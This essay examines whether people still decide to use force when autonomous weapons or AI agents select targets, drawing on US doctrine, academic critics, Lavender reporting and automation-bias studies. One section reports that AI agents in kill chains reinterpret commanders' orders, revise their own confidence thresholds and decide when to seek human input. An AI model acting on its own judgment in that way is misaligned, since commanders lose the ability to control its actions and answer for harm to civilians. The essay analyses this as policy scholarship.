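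An arrow also lands after the archer has let go of it, but an autonomous weapon can use the gap between release and impact to compare the people below with a description and steer towards whoever fits. Conroy herself required that people understand the limits of the functions they put into that gap and be able to vouch for how the weapon will behave there. She conceded that systems based on machine learning "can be very unreliable", and gave the close-in guns on ships as an example of high reliability within a narrow range. On her account, then, a weapon that nobody can vouch for falls short of being an extension of human will.

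Others defend the same side more briefly. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a different argument by Sparrow, contends that the moral distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost all cases some person is obviously responsible for deploying the weapon and for everything that follows. Wood may be right, but people can be responsible for outcomes they did not decide on, as a landlord who never repairs the stairs is responsible when a tenant falls and breaks a leg.

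Robillard's account has the same gap. He accepted that the machine's output may not match the intentions of the individuals who built and used it, and he attributed the mismatch to the blind spots of any collective enterprise. He thereby conceded that there can be a strike that no individual decided on. His office comparison has another weakness. A clerk can refer a strange file to a superior, whereas software applies its rule to strange cases and ordinary ones alike unless somebody has designed it to stop. Using software instead of people to carry out the procedure may not change who is to blame, but it can greatly affect whether anybody thinks about the case.

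*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller's criticism of opponents of these weapons, accepts that people will always have some role in such systems but argues that their role and their agency are likely to change. Tracing every outcome back to a human being, as Robillard does, cannot detect that change, because the trace always leads to someone, whether that person picked the truck or only approved the budget.

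### Two senses of "decide"

Much of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "decide", which the speed camera example illustrates. To decide can mean to weigh reasons and commit to an act, which only an agent can do, or to settle which of several possible outcomes occurs, as a coin toss decides which team kicks off.

Robillard's choice between an agent and an institution is persuasive for decisions in the reason-weighing sense. It does not apply to decisions in the settling sense, because things that are not agents often settle matters. Himmelreich's position in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) makes sense only if one distinguishes the two senses. He writes that future weapons will make life-or-death decisions with no human in the loop, but he rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether those weapons inflict harm. Both claims can be true, because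 a commander who can keep the weapon in its crate or confine it to an empty valley has a good deal of control over whether it harms anyone, even though the weapon settles whom it harms.

The critics need only show that the weapon decides in the sense of settling something left open. An ordinary engagement is enough to show this, because something important about the use of force is open at launch and a match between sensor data and the target profile settles it. Critics weaken their case when they say, as the Holy See's delegate did, that a machine "chooses" to take a life. The word invites Robillard's reply that a thing that cannot weigh reasons cannot choose, and a plainer word would support their argument just as well.

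The US argument requires the more demanding sense of "decision", in which a person must have considered and settled on using force against the things the weapon hits. The commander did this for the class of targets. The commander had reasons for destroying enemy radars in that district, and the 3.8 right strikes carry out that decision. But no one considered this particular radar with this bus behind it, or considered the lorries at all. The American argument is therefore sound about the class but incomplete about its individual members. How much the omission matters depends on how far members of the class can differ in ways that would have changed the commander's mind.

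### When the rule comes from data

The example so far assumes that people wrote the rule. The United States speaks of programming how a weapon will function in a potential combat situation, and even the Red Cross delegate spoke of a "pre-programmed" target list or profile. The word "pre-programmed" suggests both that people fixed the rule before launch and that they knew what it was. For older weapons, both are true. ARI, an American policy group that wants Congress to legislate on autonomous weapons, explains in an April 2026 report that Aegis, a warship defence system, and the Patriot air-defence missile run on fixed if-then instructions, so a given input produces a given output and engineers can trace why. These systems have caused tragic accidents, but investigators could reconstruct the logic afterwards.

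Engineers build a machine-learning system differently, by showing it many labelled examples while an algorithm adjusts millions of internal numbers until the system's answers match the labels. ARI describes these systems as "trained, not programmed", meaning that their decision rules emerge from the data, and says their performance can collapse without warning on inputs unlike those in training. A model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would not do well on Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different, and it may appear confident when it is wrong. ARI is promoting a bill, but this weakness is well established in machine learning.

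If the engineers stop the training before launch, the rule is still fixed in advance, but nobody wrote it down, and nobody can read it off the internal numbers as they could a list of frequencies. People know it mostly from its test results. In the invented search, the 1% rate of false matches was measured on test pictures, which the district may not resemble. If local lorries have boxier roofs and the true rate there is 5%, the expected number of wrong strikes rises from 4 to 20, and 84% of all strikes hit the wrong vehicle. People who write a rule by hand choose the rule, though not the vehicles it selects, while people who use a learned rule may not have chosen even its error rate.

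The United States answers that the method of machine learning matters no more to the law than whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel, because legality depends on how people use the weapon and what they expect it to do. The comparison is poor because changing a rocket's fuel does not change which vehicles it classifies as enemy radars. And if people's expectations matter, so does the method of learning, because it affects how well founded those expectations are.

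A better American answer would rely on testing. Doctors prescribe some drugs because clinical trials support them, without knowing how the drugs work, and they still decide to treat the patient. A commander can likewise adopt a rule that nobody can read, given good evidence of how it performs. This seems right, and it preserves much of the argument as it applies to learned systems. But it makes the human decision depend on how closely the test range resembles the battlefield, and an enemy will try to make the two differ.

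A reader who commented on Robillard's essay in 2017 identified part of the problem. The commenter pointed out that such a weapon must be programmed to learn and then programmed to fire on the basis of what it has learnt. Neither step is sufficient alone, and together they involve a "stretched out" line of people whose connection with the outcome is thin. Robillard had already conceded that something about learning algorithms might make a machine's decisions truly its own, which would make it an agent. A program that has learnt to recognise trucks is far from being an agent. It is a rule that no person wrote and no machine intended, and Robillard can classify it as an institution only by stretching the idea of procedures that people devise.

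### When software plans its own steps

The word "pre-programmed" is least accurate when people state a goal and software works out how to achieve it. An AI agent of this kind combines a large language model with tools such as databases, sensors and code. The model interprets an instruction, plans steps, carries them out, checks the results and repeats until it determines that the goal is met. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) considers what happens when armed forces use such agents to merge battlefield data and manage operations. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

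Davidovic attributes the appeal of these agents to their initiative, their interpretation, their pursuit of goals and a memory that changes as they work. In one of her examples, a commander gives the system only a short order, "maintain air superiority over sector 7". The system creates its own sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and intercepting them, then reorders them when a new radar track appears. In another, the agent's memory includes an earlier occasion when tree shade altered the colour of an enemy vehicle, so it proceeds at a lower level of confidence than before or sends another sensor to check. In effect, the agent has changed the confidence threshold itself, whereas in the search for radars people chose the threshold before launch.

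Older systems request human input at points that engineers set in advance, such as a particular confidence level. In an agent, according to Davidovic, the language model determines when to request it. The model has to interpret even an explicit instruction about when to stop.

She also responds to the American-style objection that people exercised their judgment during development and testing. She agrees that a human need not act at every step. But human judgment has to be part of an ordinary explanation of why the strike hit one target and not another, and she argues that it no longer is once that judgment is too far removed from the strike. If the agent breaks up the goal, reinterprets it and changes the plan as its memory grows, neither the developer's intention nor the commander's can sufficiently explain what happens. For the same reason, she doubts that a human signature at the end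 is enough. She compares the officer who signs to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police left his alibi out of the file. The omission explains the charge, even though the prosecutor signed it.

This goes a little too far. If the agent's plan ends in the destruction of an enemy fighter over sector 7, the commander's order helps explain that outcome, because it is why the force attacked enemy aircraft there at all. But Davidovic has a strong case that the order doesn't explain why the force attacked this particular aircraft, on this evidence, at this level of confidence.

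Her argument has limited application to weapons. It concerns software used before the strike, where a person usually still makes the final choice, so it mostly covers systems that the Pentagon would not class as autonomous weapons. She also bases it on how agents work rather than on a trial of a fielded system. Her main illustration is Lattice, the command software of the American company Anduril, and she notes that no public evidence shows a language-model agent at its core. She also thinks human involvement can still be valuable for simpler systems, such as object recognition on a one-way drone. But the software she discusses may be becoming more closely linked to autonomous weapons. She quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which calls for developing agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Lattice can already assign tasks to autonomous weapons.

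If people set the goal and an agent works out the rule for choosing targets, the legal premise of the American argument still holds, because the commander has duties under the law of war and the agent has none. It is also still true in a general sense that people decided to use force, since they intentionally ordered an attack on enemy aircraft or enemy radars. But they had not already decided what the weapon would treat as a target. With Phalanx, people wrote the criteria, and with a learned recogniser, they adopted criteria they could not read but had tested. When an agent revises its own criteria during the mission, there is no finished rule at launch for anyone to adopt, and the commander's position is close to that of an officer who orders a platoon leader to keep the enemy off a bridge. However, the software, unlike the platoon leader, is not a moral agent, so there may be nobody weighing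 reasons about the target.

The Pentagon's partial remedy is to require that a weapon break off or request further input when it cannot complete an engagement as intended. Firlej and Taeihagh consider this rule a form of direct human control in a directive that otherwise relies mostly on control through design. Engineers can program that condition into a gun with a fixed list of criteria, but when an agent interprets its orders, the software also determines whether the engagement still matches the commander's intentions.

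## Where people decide and review in the targeting cycle

In most attacks, people rather than software check whether a strike still matches the commander's intentions, and they keep checking after the commander approves it. The main rebuttal to the American argument is based on this practice. If officers choose a target, review the choice and sometimes cancel the attack, then the decision to use force isn't a single event that someone can complete before launch and program into a machine.

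The Pentagon's targeting manual is a fair test of the rebuttal because its purpose is to instruct American staffs, not to argue with diplomats in Geneva. *Joint Targeting*, which the US Department of Defense (2018) issued for all the services, divides the work into six phases. Staffs may overlap them or return to earlier ones when plans change.

### The six phases

The cycle begins when the joint force commander, who leads all the forces in an operation, turns guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense into military objectives. The commander also sets priorities among kinds of target, criteria for identifying them, and rules about who else may approve them. If the objective is to open a corridor for aircraft, an air-defence radar beside a village market becomes a likely target before anyone has mentioned it. The commander can still spare it by withholding authority to attack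 anything in that area.

In target development, intelligence analysts work out how the enemy's air defences fit together and open a file on the radar. If they doubt what it is, the commander can ask other intelligence agencies to vet it. A validation board then checks the radar against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when and how forces may attack. The radar can fail this check or pass with restrictions, such as a ban on using cluster munitions against it. Hospitals, schools and embassies go on a separate no-strike list.

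The legal researcher Merel Ekelhof described NATO's very similar version of this phase in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), drawing on doctrine, military exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Studying a whole enemy system can take many months, and intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. They consider the consequences of attacking a target and of leaving it alone. Ekelhof argues that most target selection happens in this phase, before anyone has chosen a weapon.

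In the next step, capabilities analysis, specialists match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. For the radar, they might find that a smaller bomb lowers the estimate. If they expect the harm to exceed a set level, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The manual forbids anyone to settle the matter "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". It also warns that the estimates hold only for the conditions the analysts assumed, and that minor differences can make them inaccurate.

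The commander's decision phase fits the American argument best, because a known officer makes a choice at a known time. Staff present a prioritized list of targets to the joint force commander, who approves, rejects or amends it. Subordinate commanders then issue orders to the units that will attack. A listed target may still not be attacked, because priorities and available forces change.

During mission planning and execution, the unit that received the order works out the details, and staff check whether the target still serves the commander's aims and is still at its recorded location. If the target has moved, or friendly troops have reached its location, they can change or cancel the mission. The cycle ends with assessment, in which analysts establish what the weapon hit and whether the strike achieved its purpose. Their findings can prevent an unnecessary second strike.

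### From finding a target to striking it

Within the execution phase, crews and headquarters follow a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. They find something that may be a target, fix its position, confirm what it is, and track it. If they lose it, they will probably have to fix it again. In the "target" step, operations staff check the target again against the law and the rules of engagement, estimate the collateral damage, choose a method of attack and obtain approval. Engaging means passing on the order and striking. The assessment is a first report on the damage, and it may lead to a second attack.

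The Pentagon describes the "target" step as when "the decision is made to engage the target". American doctrine therefore has one decision in the commander's phase and another during execution. If the target appeared unexpectedly, the decision during execution may be the only one anybody made about it. If it was already on the list, crews "confirm, verify, and validate previous decisions". That wording seems to fit the American view, but the same sentence also allows for changes and cancellation. Controllers also keep checking the target's identity during the engagement, in case something happens that "may affect the engagement decision".

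The United States could answer that people can review a decision only if somebody has already made it. A couple who book a wedding have decided to marry, even though either can still call it off. This answer is right, and it defeats the crude version of the rebuttal, in which nobody decides anything until the last second. But if the wedding goes ahead, it reflects what the couple want on the day, because they could have backed out. An officer who approves a strike in the morning and leaves a crew to watch the target has made this kind of decision. If the officer instead arranges for nobody to look again, the decision is more demanding because it must allow for everything that could change by evening.

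### The F-16 and the compound

Pilots do not always weigh the law before releasing a bomb, though the manual, which describes how the cycle ought to work, might give the impression that they do. Ekelhof made this point in *Autonomous weapons*, an essay on the ICRC's law and policy blog, by following a routine mission. An F-16 fighter takes off at night, in thick cloud and heavy rain, to attack a military compound. It carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation.

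Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to hit, the recommended weapons and the weather forecast. The package also includes a collateral damage estimate, which rates the risk to civilians as low if the crew take certain measures.

To find the target, the pilot then flies to the area from which the bombs can reach it. The pilot can't see the compound through the cloud and typically doesn't confirm what it is, relying instead on the aircraft's systems and the staff who validated the target. Tracking a building takes no effort. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without asking headquarters again. The bomb's computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses the switch, and the bomb guides itself down. Afterwards, the crew may be able to report only that it hit. The pilot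 never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

The pilot decides to trust the briefing and to press the switch. Other people decided that the compound was a military objective, which bomb to use, where it should land and how much danger to civilians was acceptable. Ekelhof says one can argue either way about whether the pilot exercises meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36 has said that pressing a fire button without awareness, when prompted by a computer, isn't control in a substantive sense. But the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks this is probably the wrong thing to argue about, because control in such a mission is "distributed" among many people across the cycle. In Ekelhof's view, negotiators should ask how the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions.

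Requiring the last person to touch a weapon to judge the target would rule out a routine strike that few people in Geneva have proposed to ban. Ekelhof warns that rules based on such a misunderstanding could weaken existing law.

However, the case helps the United States less than it first appears to. The pilot can decide so little because colleagues have already studied this particular compound, what stands around it and what the blast would reach. The compound also can't move closer to civilians. Its surroundings may still have changed since the last photograph. For example, a bus could have stopped at the gate, and the pilot wouldn't see it through the cloud. The United States can fairly say that ordinary strikes run this risk too. But someone in the chain, even if not the pilot, decided to attack that compound.

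### Replacing the aircraft

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft flies the same route and drops the same bombs on the same coordinates. No pilot is there to press the switch or notice a fault, though a radio link could let headquarters recall the aircraft. The American argument works well here because people still decide nearly everything they decided before. Under the Pentagon's definition, this isn't even an autonomous weapon, since people selected the compound.

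It works less well if the commander sends the weapon that searches a district for radar vehicles.

| Check | F-16 sent to the compound | Weapon sent to search the district | What happens to the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims and rules of engagement | Commander sets them | Commander sets them | Remains |
| Validating the target | Staff validate this compound | Staff validate a class of vehicle | Remains for the class, vanishes for the individual vehicle |
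| Choosing the munition | Staff match it to the compound | Staff match it to the type of vehicle | Remains |
| Estimating civilian harm | Staff study the compound's surroundings | Staff estimate for the whole area and period | Moves earlier and becomes more general |
| Confirming identity | Staff do it before take-off | Software does it after launch | Vanishes as a human check |
| Approving the attack | Commander approves this target, pilot releases the bomb | Commander approves the launch | Moves earlier |
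| Cancelling | Headquarters or pilot can cancel until release | People can cancel only if they are watching and have a working link | Remains or vanishes, depending on the weapon |
| Assessing the result | Staff check damage to a known place | Staff may first have to discover what the weapon hit | Remains, but becomes harder |

The lack of a known target weakens the harm estimate most. For the compound, an analyst can mark the blast area on a map and count the houses inside it. For the search, the analyst has to imagine a typical radar vehicle somewhere in the district, so the estimate will be too high if the vehicle is in an empty field and far too low if it is beside the market.

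The order of events also changes. People approve an attack with the searching weapon before anyone knows whether there is a target, whereas in the manual's sequence they approve it after finding and identifying one. Article 36 treats this as the defining feature of such attacks. Its *Targeting people* (2019) describes the use of force at times and places that planners don't specify, with sensors and algorithms carrying out "the human decision to attack". So even a group that campaigns against these weapons accepts that people make a decision to attack. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise expects that autonomy will never remove people from decision-making completely. It describes the concern that autonomy puts more distance in time, space and understanding between people's decisions and the consequences.

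Mark Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) defends the lawful use of autonomous weapons, but it also shows most clearly the human review that is lost when they select targets. Roorda distinguished a specific target that staff have fully developed, such as "enemy vehicle X at location Y", from a target that belongs to an approved set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. Even after the set is approved, NATO forces that detect a vehicle of that type have to collect more information about it, nominate it and get approval from someone with the authority to order an engagement. Forces on the offensive need this approval, but troops returning fire don't.

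NATO treats approving a class of targets and approving an individual target in that class as separate human acts. A weapon that strikes whatever matches its profile skips the second approval, and the United States argues as though the first included it. An alliance could change its procedure and let whoever launches the weapon approve individual targets, but that person would then have authority to approve targets that nobody has yet seen.

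### The point of no return

Roorda nevertheless came to a conclusion close to the American one. He argued that every use of force has a "central decision", made at the last moment when people can still influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogramme in flight, it comes some time after launch, when reprogramming stops being feasible. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks, it comes when the platform sets off, before it has detected any tank. In each case, a person allows events to pass that point after a great deal of planning. Roorda therefore denied that weapon systems are ever truly autonomous, and he thought that people who describe humans as "out of the loop" must be using a very narrow definition of the loop.

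According to Roorda, the person making the central decision must know the present situation, how the weapon is likely to behave, how accurate the intelligence is and what the law and orders require. That person must also consider how the situation could change before the weapon takes effect. This is much harder for a commander whose weapon will search for hours than for the sniper, whose bullet arrives almost at once. Roorda recommended making it easier with the kinds of limits on time, place and target that American guidance also suggests. If the commander still isn't convinced that the effects will be lawful, they should delay the launch.

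He also noticed that commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one because they can't predict how it will respond, even though it may be able to cope with a complicated battlefield. If he is right, armies that follow his advice will use their most sophisticated weapons on uncomplicated battlefields.

Roorda's account is persuasive about who is in charge. But people can lose influence over a choice without having made it. If anything, the phrase "point of no return" favors the critics, because it implies that important things will still happen after that point.

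When the central decision is made also depends partly on the weapon's design. Engineers can add a camera and a radio link so that an operator can stop each attack, which moves the decision to shortly before impact. This restores a real check if the operator has time to look and the enemy doesn't jam the signal. But a weapon that has to wait for a reply may lose the target. An army may have good reasons to leave out the link, but it can't then claim that there was nothing left for a person to check.

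### What the iceberg shows

Ekelhof later charted the whole process with Giacomo Persi Paoli at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (2020) shows it as an iceberg, with the political decision to intervene at the bottom and the strike at the visible tip. Only the last six of about two dozen steps are part of carrying out a mission. American diplomats could use the chart almost unchanged to support their argument, since it shows people making critical decisions long before anybody deploys a weapon.

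The same chart also lists what people may have to do shortly before and during an attack. UNIDIR's Spanish edition, *El elemento humano en las decisiones sobre el uso de la fuerza* (2023), notes that if people observe changes while tracking a target, they may have to reassess whether the attack is lawful. During the engagement itself, they may be legally required to suspend or cancel the attack, which matters when judging whether planning alone is enough. Planners also have to consider what they will do if they lose communications.

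One of the chart's lower steps concerns the casualty threshold that political authorities may set, which is the number of civilian deaths a commander may risk without special permission from above. UNIDIR stresses that this isn't the legal test of proportionality. If the expected deaths exceed the threshold, a more senior person has to consider the case. People also set an autonomous weapon's matching threshold in advance, but when a score exceeds it, the weapon attacks without anyone considering the case.

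Ekelhof and Persi Paoli left self-defence out of their chart, and Ekelhof set Phalanx aside in her 2018 article for the same reason: a crew facing an incoming missile has no time for target boards. Because the targeting cycle hardly applies to Phalanx, the United States can't use Phalanx to show that the cycle works without a final human check, and critics can't use the cycle to show that something is wrong with Phalanx.

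One can recognise that people exercise judgment throughout the targeting cycle without accepting the American conclusion. Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws it. He gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but only on it if the loop is the control of speed and distance. He adds that the phrase sets no minimum quality for the human contribution and draws attention away from what people did earlier in the cycle. The US government would agree with him up to this point, but he wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting, exercised by various means at different stages. He believes that American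 practice already amounts to such a standard in a disjointed form.

### Review when machines set the pace

Both the rebuttal and the American reply to it assume that people who review a target really examine it, but software is changing how long they have to do so. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps to identify targets. With twenty people, the corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand had in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Some of the work saved may be unimportant clerical work. But twenty people have fewer chances to notice a mistake than two thousand, and less time for each target if the number of targets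 grows.

The most serious allegations about hurried review concern Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Lavender recommended targets but did not fire at them, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. As the Lieber Institute summarizes it, the investigation alleged that officers often spent only about twenty seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases, and that the rules allowed up to twenty civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking Hamas member. The officers told Abraham that they used the twenty seconds mainly to check that the target was a man.

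An officer who spent twenty seconds on each person would approve 180 targets in an hour. With an error rate of 10%, about 18 would be the wrong people, and checking their sex would catch few of those mistakes.

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even in the milder account, commanders decided once, for thousands of people, how much certainty was enough, much as the engineers set one threshold for every vehicle in the search for radars.

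If the allegations are true, they weaken both sides' arguments in Geneva. They show that a person who must approve each strike may contribute very little, as the United States had warned in its remark about operators who press a button by reflex. The strikes in Gaza would have met the demand of critics who ask only for a human being at the last step. But the American argument relies on judgment exercised earlier, by staff who validate targets and estimate harm, and such software speeds up their work. An officer who spends twenty seconds on a name has decided very little before the weapon is used.

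Experiments give some idea of how easily people defer to a machine. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked volunteers to play a drone operator. In each of twelve rounds, the volunteers saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The volunteers said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot agree or disagree, and could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its advice was random.

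In the laboratory experiment, 135 volunteers changed their identification in 58.3% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their answers after the robot disagreed were right only 53.8% of the time. In an online version with 423 people, participants changed their identification in 67.3% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. They also changed their minds about whether to kill in about two thirds of these cases.

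The volunteers weren't soldiers, and the researchers made the task hard on purpose and gave no feedback on who had been right. Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedure. They didn't test a human adviser, so the volunteers might have deferred just as readily to a confident colleague. The study does show that a second look can make a decision worse if it consists of listening to a bad adviser.

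Kahn and colleagues compared how future officers respond to advice from an algorithm and from a human analyst. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, some of it wrong, and could revise their answers. The cadets changed their answers 14% of the time, compared with 23% for 702 university-educated members of the public, aged 25 or under, in an earlier survey in nine countries. The cadets were also more sceptical that AI is more accurate than people.

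The researchers take this as limited evidence that military education reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. It may, but the cadets were also better at the task, having got 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to change their minds. Improvements in the software may also counteract training. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied, presumably because they had stopped expecting mistakes.

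Wrongly rejecting a machine's output can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and according to Kahn and colleagues its crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. A reviewer therefore has to be able to tell when the machine is wrong, which takes independent information and time to consider it. The cadets took a median of twelve minutes to complete a survey in which each judged ten aircraft. At the pace Abraham's sources described, an officer would have approved thirty-six people as targets in that time.

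## Whether judgment exercised in planning is enough

An officer who spends only seconds on each target adds little judgment, so the United States has a fair reason to prefer judgment exercised earlier, when people have time to think. Its argument also commits it to that preference. If a weapon only carries out what people have already decided, any protection for civilians near the target, such as shoppers beside a radar, has to be in place before launch.

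### What the Pentagon requires before launch

People can exercise judgment before an autonomous weapon selects a target through seven safeguards: design, testing, legal review, the target profile, limits on area and duration, training, and the decision to activate the weapon. The US Department of Defense directive revised in 2023 covers all seven, but some in much more detail than others.

| Safeguard | What the directive requires | What stays open |
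|---|---|---|
| Design | Controls that trained operators readily understand, protection against tampering, and room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" | How much judgment anyone exercises in a given attack |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and new tests after changes | Whether the battlefield resembles the trials |
| Legal review | A preliminary review before formal development and a completed one before fielding | Whether a particular attack is lawful |
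| Target profile | Selection logic and a plan of use that account for risks to non-targets | What stands beside an object that matches |
| Area and duration | Attacks that stay within the limits commanders intend | How wide or long those limits may be |
| Training | Certified operators who understand the weapon's limitations | Whether they know the district |
| Activation | Appropriate care, and compliance with the law and the rules of engagement | Which facts the commander must check, and how recently |

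US policy requires senior officials to review an approved weapon again if engineers substantially change its algorithms or planners want to use it against a new kind of target or in new terrain. Commanders must use the weapon in ways consistent with its design and testing. The armed services must watch for changes in its operating environment that call for more tests, and reviewers must see proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A military that met all these requirements would keep many bad weapons out of service.

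But most of this work concerns the weapon rather than the particular attack. Testers and lawyers may finish years before anyone knows which district the weapon will search. They can establish how often it mistakes a lorry for a radar carrier, but not whether a market in that district will be open during the attack. Only the limits on area and duration and the decision to activate the weapon depend on where and when it will be used, and the directive gives the least guidance on these. It sets no maximum search area or duration. A commander could have the weapon search a whole province for three days and still satisfy the provision on limits, as long as the weapon stayed within them.

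The directive also sets no maximum error rate. Its glossary explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and doesn't mean never engaging targets. That is reasonable, since any army that fires will make some mistakes, but it leaves the officials who approve each weapon to decide what is acceptable.

The directive's central requirement is that designers build weapons "to allow" commanders and operators to exercise judgment, which is weaker than requiring them to exercise it. Other provisions go further. The services must certify that operators have learned to exercise that judgment, and anyone who authorizes an attack must do so with appropriate care. But nothing in the directive requires a commander to look at the district again after launch.

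Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its policy on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that, in 2019, congressional researchers knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review created in 2012. Asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing or human-judgment requirements. Congress has passed a provision on notification of these waivers, which the AGORA database of AI legislation lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

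### Did the January 2026 memo drop human judgment?

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warned that a Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. If so, the American argument would no longer be supported by the policy that US diplomats cite most often in Geneva.

The memo's public text doesn't bear this out. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued it on 9 January 2026 as the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. It doesn't mention the human-judgment requirement or Directive 3000.09, so it neither repeals nor reaffirms them. A classified annex might do either. But in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the requirement as current. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President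 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which implies that it was still in force. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

Human Rights Watch had better grounds for its broader worry. Hegseth told officials to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, including those in Directive 3000.09. He also wanted officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The American argument depends heavily on testing, because people who let software choose individual targets need good evidence of what it will do. Hurrying the tests would therefore weaken the argument more than dropping the phrase about human judgment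 would.

Some senators want to put the requirement into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill of June 2026 would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stricter than requiring weapons to be designed to allow such judgment, although the bill keeps the flexible word "appropriate". In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, said he wasn't very worried about a new directive because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

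### Good faith and due diligence

A policy governs only the government that adopts it, so in Geneva the United States also offers a legal test. The test comes from draft articles that the United States proposed with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and summarized for the Secretary-General in 2024. Under this test, a combatant may rely on a weapon's autonomous functions if the reliance is in good faith, in light of the information available at the time, and consistent with due diligence in applying distinction, proportionality and precautions.

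Whether a combatant is diligent in relying on an autonomous function may depend on how well they expect it to perform, what alternatives customary military practice offers, and how urgent the situation is. All three factors support a ship's crew using a self-aiming gun against an incoming missile. Testers have measured the gun's performance for decades, a sailor aiming by hand would do worse, and waiting could sink the ship.

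The weapon that searches a district for radars does less well on this test. Its expected performance depends on traffic as well as software. The commander may have alternatives, such as sending a drone with a live camera first, and a few hours' delay may do little harm unless the radar is about to guide missiles against friendly aircraft. The search can still be lawful, but the commander needs better evidence than the ship's crew does. That result is sensible, which counts in the test's favor.

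The United States wrote in 2019 that when a machine only advises, a person with good reason to doubt its assessment and enough time should seek further information before acting. That recommendation is hard to apply to a weapon that both assesses and strikes. Nobody is there to notice a reason for doubt or ask for more information, unless engineers have given the weapon a way to detect that its assessment is uncertain and a link through which to report it.

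The test also doesn't settle how long a combatant may keep relying on the same information. A commander may launch a weapon in good faith at noon, using photographs taken that morning, and the weapon may still be searching for targets at midnight.

### The duty to stop

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive harm. Even after planning, an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the objective isn't military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

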